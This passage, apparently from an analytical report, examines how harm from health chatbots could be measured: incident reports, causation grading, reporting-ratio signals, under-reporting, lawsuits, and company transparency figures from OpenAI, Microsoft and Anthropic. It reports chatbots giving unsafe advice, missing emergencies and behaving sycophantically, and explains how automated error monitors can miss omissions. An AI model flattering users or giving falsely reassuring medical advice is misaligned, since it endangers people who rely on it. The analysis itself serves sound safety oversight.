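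ECRI's ranking is an expert judgement about where attention is most needed. The announcement gives no injury count or error rate, so it isn't evidence that chatbots hurt more people than, for example, misconnected feeding tubes, which are part of the fifth item. In its most detailed example, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during surgery, which could cause burns. ECRI itself asked the chatbot about the placement, and a surgical team would ask that question, not someone at home.

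ECRI also tested only general chatbots and left out ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. That was sensible, because many people use general chatbots for health. ECRI mainly advises users to check a chatbot's answers with a knowledgeable source, which is harder to do outside working hours, when fewer of those sources are available.

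### What a useful report contains

*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* includes a standard form on which clinicians can record incidents and near misses. For a case in which a member of the public acted alone, investigators would need at least the following:

| Item | What it would show in Daniel's case | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Whether he mentioned his arm, and whether the chatbot asked | Daniel and the company |
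| Model version, date and time | Which system gave the advice | The company |
| Settings | Whether it used search, stored memories or his medical records | Mostly the company |
| Action taken | How long he waited, and what he had planned before asking | Daniel and his wife |
| Outcome | Whether he had a heart attack, and how much damage it did | The hospital |
| Judgement of causation | How likely it is that better advice would have prevented the damage | An independent assessor |

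The bromide report lacks the first three items, and the Winters complaint contains only the messages his lawyers selected. The MHRA (2026) warns that systems based on language models can shift significantly without an explicit design change, which is why an exact time matters.

No single party has all the information listed in the table. A good reporting form would therefore let Daniel attach the conversation with one tap and give permission to obtain the hospital's findings. The company would add the version and settings automatically. The report should go to an independent body as well as the company, because the company has an interest in how the case looks.

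### Judging whether the advice caused the injury

Drug safety assessors commonly grade the link between a drug and a reaction as certain, probable, possible or unlikely. They look at the timing, consider other causes, and check whether the reaction stops when the patient stops taking the drug. Investigators can't withdraw a chatbot's advice in the same way. They can rerun the conversation a hundred times on the same model version and count how often the bad advice recurs, but they can't learn from this what the patient would have done without the chatbot.

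Data on similar people can help. Suppose that 60% of people with Daniel's symptoms wait overnight after an answer like his, and 40% wait when they have had no advice. If the answer never prompts anyone to go sooner, its share of the delays that follow it is:

(60% − 40%) ÷ 60% = one third

Suppose also that delay caused the damage in half of those cases. The chance that the advice caused the damage in any one case would then be about one in six, which an assessor could fairly rate as "possible" at most. But among 600 such reports, better advice would have prevented about 100 injuries, and a register that kept only "probable" cases would miss all of them.

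### A warning signal, worked through

Once reports accumulate, analysts can look for a kind of harm that is unusually common among the reports on one product. Drug regulators do this with the proportional reporting ratio. The numbers below are invented.

| | Missed emergencies | All other complaints | Total reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| All other systems | 30 | 870 | 900 |

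Missed emergencies make up 10% of the reports on System A and 3.3% of those on the others:

ratio = (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (30 ÷ 900) = 3

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 5.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A common rule in drug safety is to flag any pairing with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. Here the statistic is about 17. An analyst would be right to investigate System A, for example by asking auditors to test it with more emergencies.

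But the ratio doesn't show that System A misses more emergencies per conversation. That depends on how many health conversations each system has had:

| Health conversations | Reported misses per million, System A | Reported misses per million, others | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A 10 million, others 45 million | 2.0 | 0.67 | System A, three times as high |
| System A 60 million, others 30 million | 0.33 | 1.0 | The others, three times as high |

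The ratio is 3 in both rows. In the second row, System A stands out only because its users report so few other problems. If its developer fixed a fault behind 100 of the other 180 reports, missed emergencies would make up 20 of the remaining 100, and the ratio would rise to 6 even though the product had improved.

Publicity can also distort the ratio. Suppose half of System A's 20 reports came from people who had read a news story about a missed heart attack and would not otherwise have reported. Without them, the ratio would be (10 ÷ 190) ÷ (30 ÷ 900), or about 1.6, and the usual rule would not flag System A. Real usage figures would solve the denominator problem but would not correct for publicity, because they don't measure what share of injuries people report.

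### Why most cases would go unreported

Errors can go unreported even when a reporting scheme exists. The MHRA has urged family doctors to report inaccuracies in AI tools, but Pulse magazine reports that the MHRA found no reports about AI scribes, which write up consultations, when it searched the Yellow Card database. The head of the family doctors' professional body told Pulse that scribes may invent details, so the lack of reports is more likely due to doctors not reporting errors than to scribes making none. According to the health technology news site HTN (2026), respondents to a national commission on AI regulation also complained of under-reporting and low awareness of the scheme.

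When a chatbot contributes to an injury, the doctor may not know there is anything to report. Etkin and Joralemon cite a survey in which 29% of US physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI, and research showing that patients mention their use of herbal and similar remedies only about a third of the time, often because nobody asks. If a third of injured people told their doctor about the chatbot, and one in ten of those doctors filed a report, 1,000 injuries would produce about 33 reports. The rate would probably be lowest for false reassurance, because some people who were wrongly reassured would die at home without telling a doctor about the chatbot.

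Etkin and Joralemon suggest that clinicians should routinely ask patients whether they have used a chatbot for advice about symptoms or medication. Asking takes little effort and could both increase the number of reports and help researchers study harm. If hospitals asked every heart attack patient, researchers could compare chatbot use among those who arrived late and those who arrived promptly. A higher rate among the late arrivals would link chatbot use to delay without requiring usage data from companies. It would not prove that chatbots caused the delay, because people with milder symptoms may be more likely both to ask a chatbot and to wait.

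Researchers can look for failures directly instead of relying on people to report them. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, a study of a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, researchers used software to screen 2,035 real conversations, picked out 212 for closer attention and confirmed five critical failures. Four of the five were in conversations that the automatic scoring had rated good. Because the total number of conversations is known, a failure rate can be calculated, and it is about one in 400. That rate is a minimum, because experts didn't examine every conversation closely, and it counts failures in the answers, not injuries.

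Such reviews require someone to read private conversations. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, notes that consumer chatbots are not covered by the safeguards that protect National Health Service data. A full log may also mention relatives, employers or illegal drugs, so a patient willing to report a rash from a tablet might not want to share it. Investigators could keep the full log under medical confidentiality and publish only a summary.

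Investigators also can't rerun a conversation if the model has been withdrawn. Companies could keep each retired version, with its hidden instructions, available to accredited investigators for a few years. Storing a model costs little compared with running it for the public, but keeping the surrounding software working would take more effort.

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where users, relatives and health professionals can report harm, as they do for drugs. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* proposes standard reports combined with active surveillance and, for widely used products, independent oversight. Combining reports with surveillance is better, because a register alone would have every problem in the invented example.

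Britain has gone furthest towards official reform. Its national commission recommended improving the Yellow Card scheme, more regular performance reports and fines for manufacturers that break the rules, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)). Most of these measures concern medical devices. The most important one for general chatbots may be the proposed update to the definition of a medical device, if the new definition covers them.

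### Lawsuits as a source of evidence

A lawsuit can reveal more than a voluntary report because, once the parties begin exchanging evidence, a court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs, version records and internal safety tests. These would supply most of the information listed for the company in the table of report contents. Such lawsuits have become easier to bring since May 2025, when a US federal court held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot can count as a product in a claim about defective design, as Etkin and Joralemon recount. State attorneys general can also sue, and Kentucky's sued Character Technologies in January 2026.

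Litigation is still a poor way to count harm. It favours cases with severe injuries, long chat histories and families who can find a lawyer. Someone whose heart attack was worse than it needed to be is unlikely to sue. Fear of being sued may also discourage companies from recording their own near misses, a problem that confidential reporting solves for hospitals. Much of the evidence may also stay private, because courts can seal documents and the parties can settle. The *Garcia* case was settled in January 2026, before any appeal court had reviewed the ruling.

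## What companies' transparency reports show and leave out

Lawsuits and incident reports reveal individual failures, but only the companies see every conversation, so only they can measure how often failures occur. In June 2026, OpenAI said that automatic monitors check ChatGPT's health responses for possible factual errors, and that the share with at least one flagged error had fallen by 71% in two months. The comparison covered "billions of messages a week", far more than any outside researcher could test.

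### How the monitor works

OpenAI doesn't describe the monitor behind the 71% figure, but its system card (a company's published account of a model's safety tests), *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), describes a similar tool for testing models before release. The tool uses a second language model with web access to check each response and mark the claims it classifies as false. A monitor of real conversations also has to identify which ones are about health. The flag rate is the share of health responses with at least one marked claim.

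A monitor that looks for false statements can miss a dangerous omission. If a chatbot tells Daniel that antacids relieve heartburn but doesn't mention heart attacks, the monitor would find nothing false. Omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors in the NOHARM test, so a large fall in factual errors could leave the most dangerous failures almost unchanged.

OpenAI's other results support this concern. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026) on 5 May, during the two months. DataNorth's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Instant* reports that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which supports the claim that factual errors fell. But on HealthBench Consensus, which covers the behaviours physicians most agreed were important, the score rose only from 94.6 to 94.7. OpenAI's physician panel found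 fewer missed red flags, but the company didn't publish the numbers.

### What the 71% figure leaves out

The most important omission is the starting rate. A 71% fall could mean a drop from 5% of responses to 1.45%, or from 0.5% to 0.145%. With a billion health responses a week, 14.5 million would still have a flagged error in the first case and 1.45 million in the second.

OpenAI has published such levels before. Its 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim as 20.6% for GPT-4o and 11.6% for the main GPT-5 model. These figures cover all topics, not just health. They also separate major errors from minor ones. The June figure doesn't, so a wrong date for a drug's approval may count as much in it as a wrong dose.

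The rate can also change because people ask different questions. Suppose the monitor flags 6% of answers about medication and 1% of answers about general wellness. If medication questions fall from half of the total to a fifth, the overall rate drops from 3.5% to 2% even though neither kind of answer has improved. A shift that large in two months is unlikely, unless OpenAI also changed its definition of a health question.

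Shorter answers could also lower the rate, because they contain fewer claims that might be wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of at least one error, and an answer with five has a 10% chance. Shorter answers probably don't explain the 71%, since GPT-5.5 Instant's answers on HealthBench were about 11% longer than its predecessor's.

The flags also can't show whether a false claim harmed anyone.

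### Why the monitor's accuracy matters

A monitor misses some faulty answers and wrongly flags some sound ones:

flag rate = (share of answers that are faulty × share of those it catches) + (share that are sound × share of those it wrongly flags)

The table below is based on a hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. In both rows, the true share of faulty answers falls by 80%.

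| True share of faulty answers | Correct flags, as a share of all answers | False alarms, as a share of all answers | Flag rate | Fall in flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% → 1% | 4.00% → 0.80% | 0.95% → 0.99% | 4.95% → 1.79% | 64% |
| 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.40% → 0.08% | 0.995% → 0.999% | 1.40% → 1.08% | 23% |

False alarms make an improvement look smaller than it is, especially when errors are rare, because they remain even after the answers improve. OpenAI's answers may therefore have improved more than its figures show. If the monitor and the mix of questions stayed the same, false alarms made up at most 29% of the original flags, and true errors fell by at least 71%.

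If the monitor became worse at catching errors, errors would have fallen by less than flags did. Suppose the monitor never raises a false alarm, but catches 80% of the old model's errors and only 40% of the new model's, because the new model's errors are subtler. A 71% fall in flags would then mean that errors fell by only 42%.

A company can correct for both kinds of mistake by having physicians read a random sample of flagged answers and another of unflagged ones. In the first row of the table, the final flag rate is 1.79%. Suppose physicians confirm 447 of 1,000 flagged answers as faulty, and find 10 faulty answers among 5,000 unflagged ones:

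1.79% × 44.7% + 98.21% × 0.2% ≈ 1.0%

This recovers the true rate, although the small number of missed errors leaves a range of roughly 0.9% to 1.2%. OpenAI could run such a check, since it says physicians have already reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for it.

### Suicidal planning and psychosis

OpenAI disclosed more about mental health in October 2025. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Applied to the 800 million regular users that OpenAI reported the following January, those rates would mean about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, with some in both groups.

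Such conversations are hard to count because possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in only about 0.01% of messages. The hypothetical monitor would flag about 1% of all messages, a hundred times the true share, and more than 99% of its flags would be false. OpenAI's detector must be much more precise, but the company didn't publish its accuracy. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false positives.

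A different classifier, which decides when to block content, has made the opposite mistake. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that when this classifier failed to block content it should have blocked, it had usually underestimated the content's severity.

In the October report, OpenAI also says that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by 65%, both in conversations about psychosis or mania and in those about suicide and self-harm. As with the 71% figure, the report doesn't give the starting rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the failure rate on a deliberately hard set of mental health conversations fell from 73% to 7%. That is a 90% reduction, compared with 65% in real traffic, so improvement on hard tests is a poor guide to how much responses improve for users.

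The disclosure has other strengths. OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other on 71 to 77% of responses, and warns that future figures may not be comparable because its methods will change. The disclosure also shows that the company can search users' conversations for a rare danger and publish how common it is. OpenAI could do the same for chest pain, and report how often the reply told the user to get emergency care.

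### Health results in system cards

OpenAI's recent system cards include HealthBench scores. The last column below comes from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from the August card. All scores include an adjustment that rewards shorter answers.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 49.6 | 51.4 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 58.3 |
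| HealthBench Hard | 20.2 | 22.9 | 28.7 | 31.4 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 32.9 | 38.4 | 44.1 | 54.0 | 64.7 |

The largest gains are on HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. On Consensus, GPT-6 Astra scored no higher than GPT-5 with reasoning did a year earlier. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which better models can't score much higher, and recommends the Professional version instead. Switching may be sensible for comparing the strongest models, but it moves attention away from the questions the public asks.

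Adjusting scores for length can change whether a model seems to have improved. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two August models, scored 50.7 on HealthBench before the adjustment, slightly below GPT-5.5 Instant's 50.9, so its whole gain on that test comes from the credit for shorter answers. Shorter answers may well help a frightened reader, but that gain doesn't show that the medical content got better.

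Some of the published results are hard to reconcile. In June, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant performed about as well as its frontier models on an aggregate of health tests that included HealthBench Professional. But the system cards list scores on that test of 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant and 51.8 for the stronger GPT-5.5. OpenAI had reported the same 38.4 when it launched the Instant model in May, and it updated the model in June, so the June claim may refer to the later version. GPT-5.6 Sol's score also differs between cards, from 54.0 in August to 60.5 in September, possibly because two versions share the name. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the test.

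The cards' tests for factual errors don't supply the information missing from the June statement. One set of prompts mixes medicine with law and finance, so it gives no separate result for health. Another uses conversations that users had flagged as wrong, but OpenAI doesn't say how many such complaints it gets or how many concern health. The company also warns that the error rates on these hard prompts don't reflect ordinary use.

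OpenAI publishes some unfavourable results. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than GPT-5.5 Instant in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company released it anyway, saying that online tests had found no increase in undesirable responses. Outsiders can't judge how reassuring this is, because the card doesn't give the results of those tests or the number of conversations they covered.

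### Reports from other companies

Microsoft's *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) sorts more than 500,000 conversations from January 2026 by purpose. General health information accounted for 40.7%, questions about symptoms and test results for 10.9%, and questions about managing a condition for 8.0%. About one in seven conversations in the last two groups were about someone other than the user.

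Software removed names and other identifying details from the conversations, a language model wrote a short summary of each one, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues worked only from these summaries. This protects privacy and works well for counting topics. But a summary of the user's purpose isn't enough to judge the answer, and they didn't try to do so. They also didn't classify questions by urgency, and they acknowledge that they can't tell what users did next.

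Anthropic has measured one aspect of Claude's answers, sycophancy, which means excessive agreement or praise. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) started from a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 10,000 of these (27%) were about health and wellness. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the guidance conversations, and in 18% of those where users pushed back. Sycophancy matters for someone like Daniel, who might insist that his arm aches from gardening, but a chatbot can disagree with a user and still be medically wrong.

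Some users told Claude that they were asking it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Anthropic plans to build tests for high-stakes subjects such as health, and suggests interviewing people afterwards to learn what they did. Those interviews could provide information about outcomes that is missing from chat logs.

Anthropic also publishes HealthBench scores, but according to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, they aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the scoring differs. Google's SymptomAI and AMIE studies, described earlier, tested research chatbots with volunteers, so they don't show how reliable Gemini is in everyday use. The comparison below covers only OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, though Google and Meta may also publish on the subject.

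### What a useful report would contain

| Item | What the company would publish | What outsiders could check | Closest existing disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volumes by topic and urgency | Counts for all health conversations, including the share that physicians consider emergencies | Whether a change in the questions explains a change in the error rate | Microsoft's topics, without urgency |
| Error rates with severity | The share of answers with minor, serious and life-threatening errors, including omissions | Whether dangerous errors are falling too | OpenAI's 71%, without levels or severity |
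| Monitor validation | The share of errors the monitor catches, and the share of its flags that physicians confirm | The true error rate, within a range | OpenAI's figures on agreement among mental health clinicians |
| Missed emergencies | The share of emergencies in which the chatbot didn't clearly advise emergency care | The risk to people like Daniel | OpenAI's 65% fall for suicide and self-harm, without levels |
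| Complaints | The number of reports of wrong health advice, and how many the company confirmed | Whether users notice failures that the monitor misses | OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations, without a count |
| Changes after updates | The same measures before and after each update, with version numbers | Whether an update made the advice worse | Benchmark scores in system cards |

The counts should cover the whole product, because most health conversations in OpenAI's early trial took place outside the dedicated health space. Companies should also publish them soon after each update. OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant on 6 August, seven weeks after publishing the 71% figure, so an annual report would mostly describe models that people no longer use.

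The number of missed emergencies is probably the most valuable figure to report and the hardest to measure. A monitor can't identify Daniel's case as an emergency if he never mentions his arm, so even a complete report based on chat logs would understate the danger. To find such cases, the company would need to follow up with a sample of users who consent.

### Why companies hold back

Privacy justifies withholding conversations much more than it justifies withholding rates. With Microsoft's method, a company can count topics without anyone reading what users wrote. Judging severity is harder because physicians need the full text. They could read conversations that users have agreed to share, as Anthropic does with those sent through its feedback button, but people who send feedback may have had unusually good or bad experiences. Asking a random sample of users for permission would produce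 a more representative set of conversations.

In July, OpenAI said it wouldn't train its models on conversations that draw on connected medical records, whatever setting the user chose. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that OpenAI can now train on these conversations unless the user opts out. If OpenAI does so, it can't convincingly argue that privacy prevents it from publishing totals from them.

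Liability is probably a stronger deterrent. The Winters lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. A published rate of missed emergencies would help a plaintiff argue that the company knew about the danger. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by barring the report as evidence while leaving the underlying logs and internal tests available to courts. Barring those records too would make it harder for injured people to prove their case.

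Companies can also reasonably fear that readers will misunderstand the figures. Suppose two chatbots both give faulty answers 1% of the time. If one company's monitor catches 80% of the errors and the other's catches 40%, and neither raises false alarms, the first company will report 0.8% and the second 0.4%, so the company with the better monitor will appear to have twice the error rate. Shared definitions and published checks of each monitor's accuracy would solve this problem, but saying less about the rates doesn't.

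Outside verification could make the figures credible without exposing conversations. An independent team could choose the random samples, have its own physicians grade them on the company's premises, and publish the corrected rate with its margin of error. Secure data access would let approved researchers run their own analyses inside the company's systems and take away only totals, leaving out very small groups so that nobody could identify a patient. Verification is quicker to arrange and would be enough to test the 71% claim, but researchers would need data access to study questions the company hadn't chosen to ask, such as whether older people get worse advice. Both require the company to keep the earlier conversations, or at least a random sample of them, because nobody can recheck a starting rate without them.
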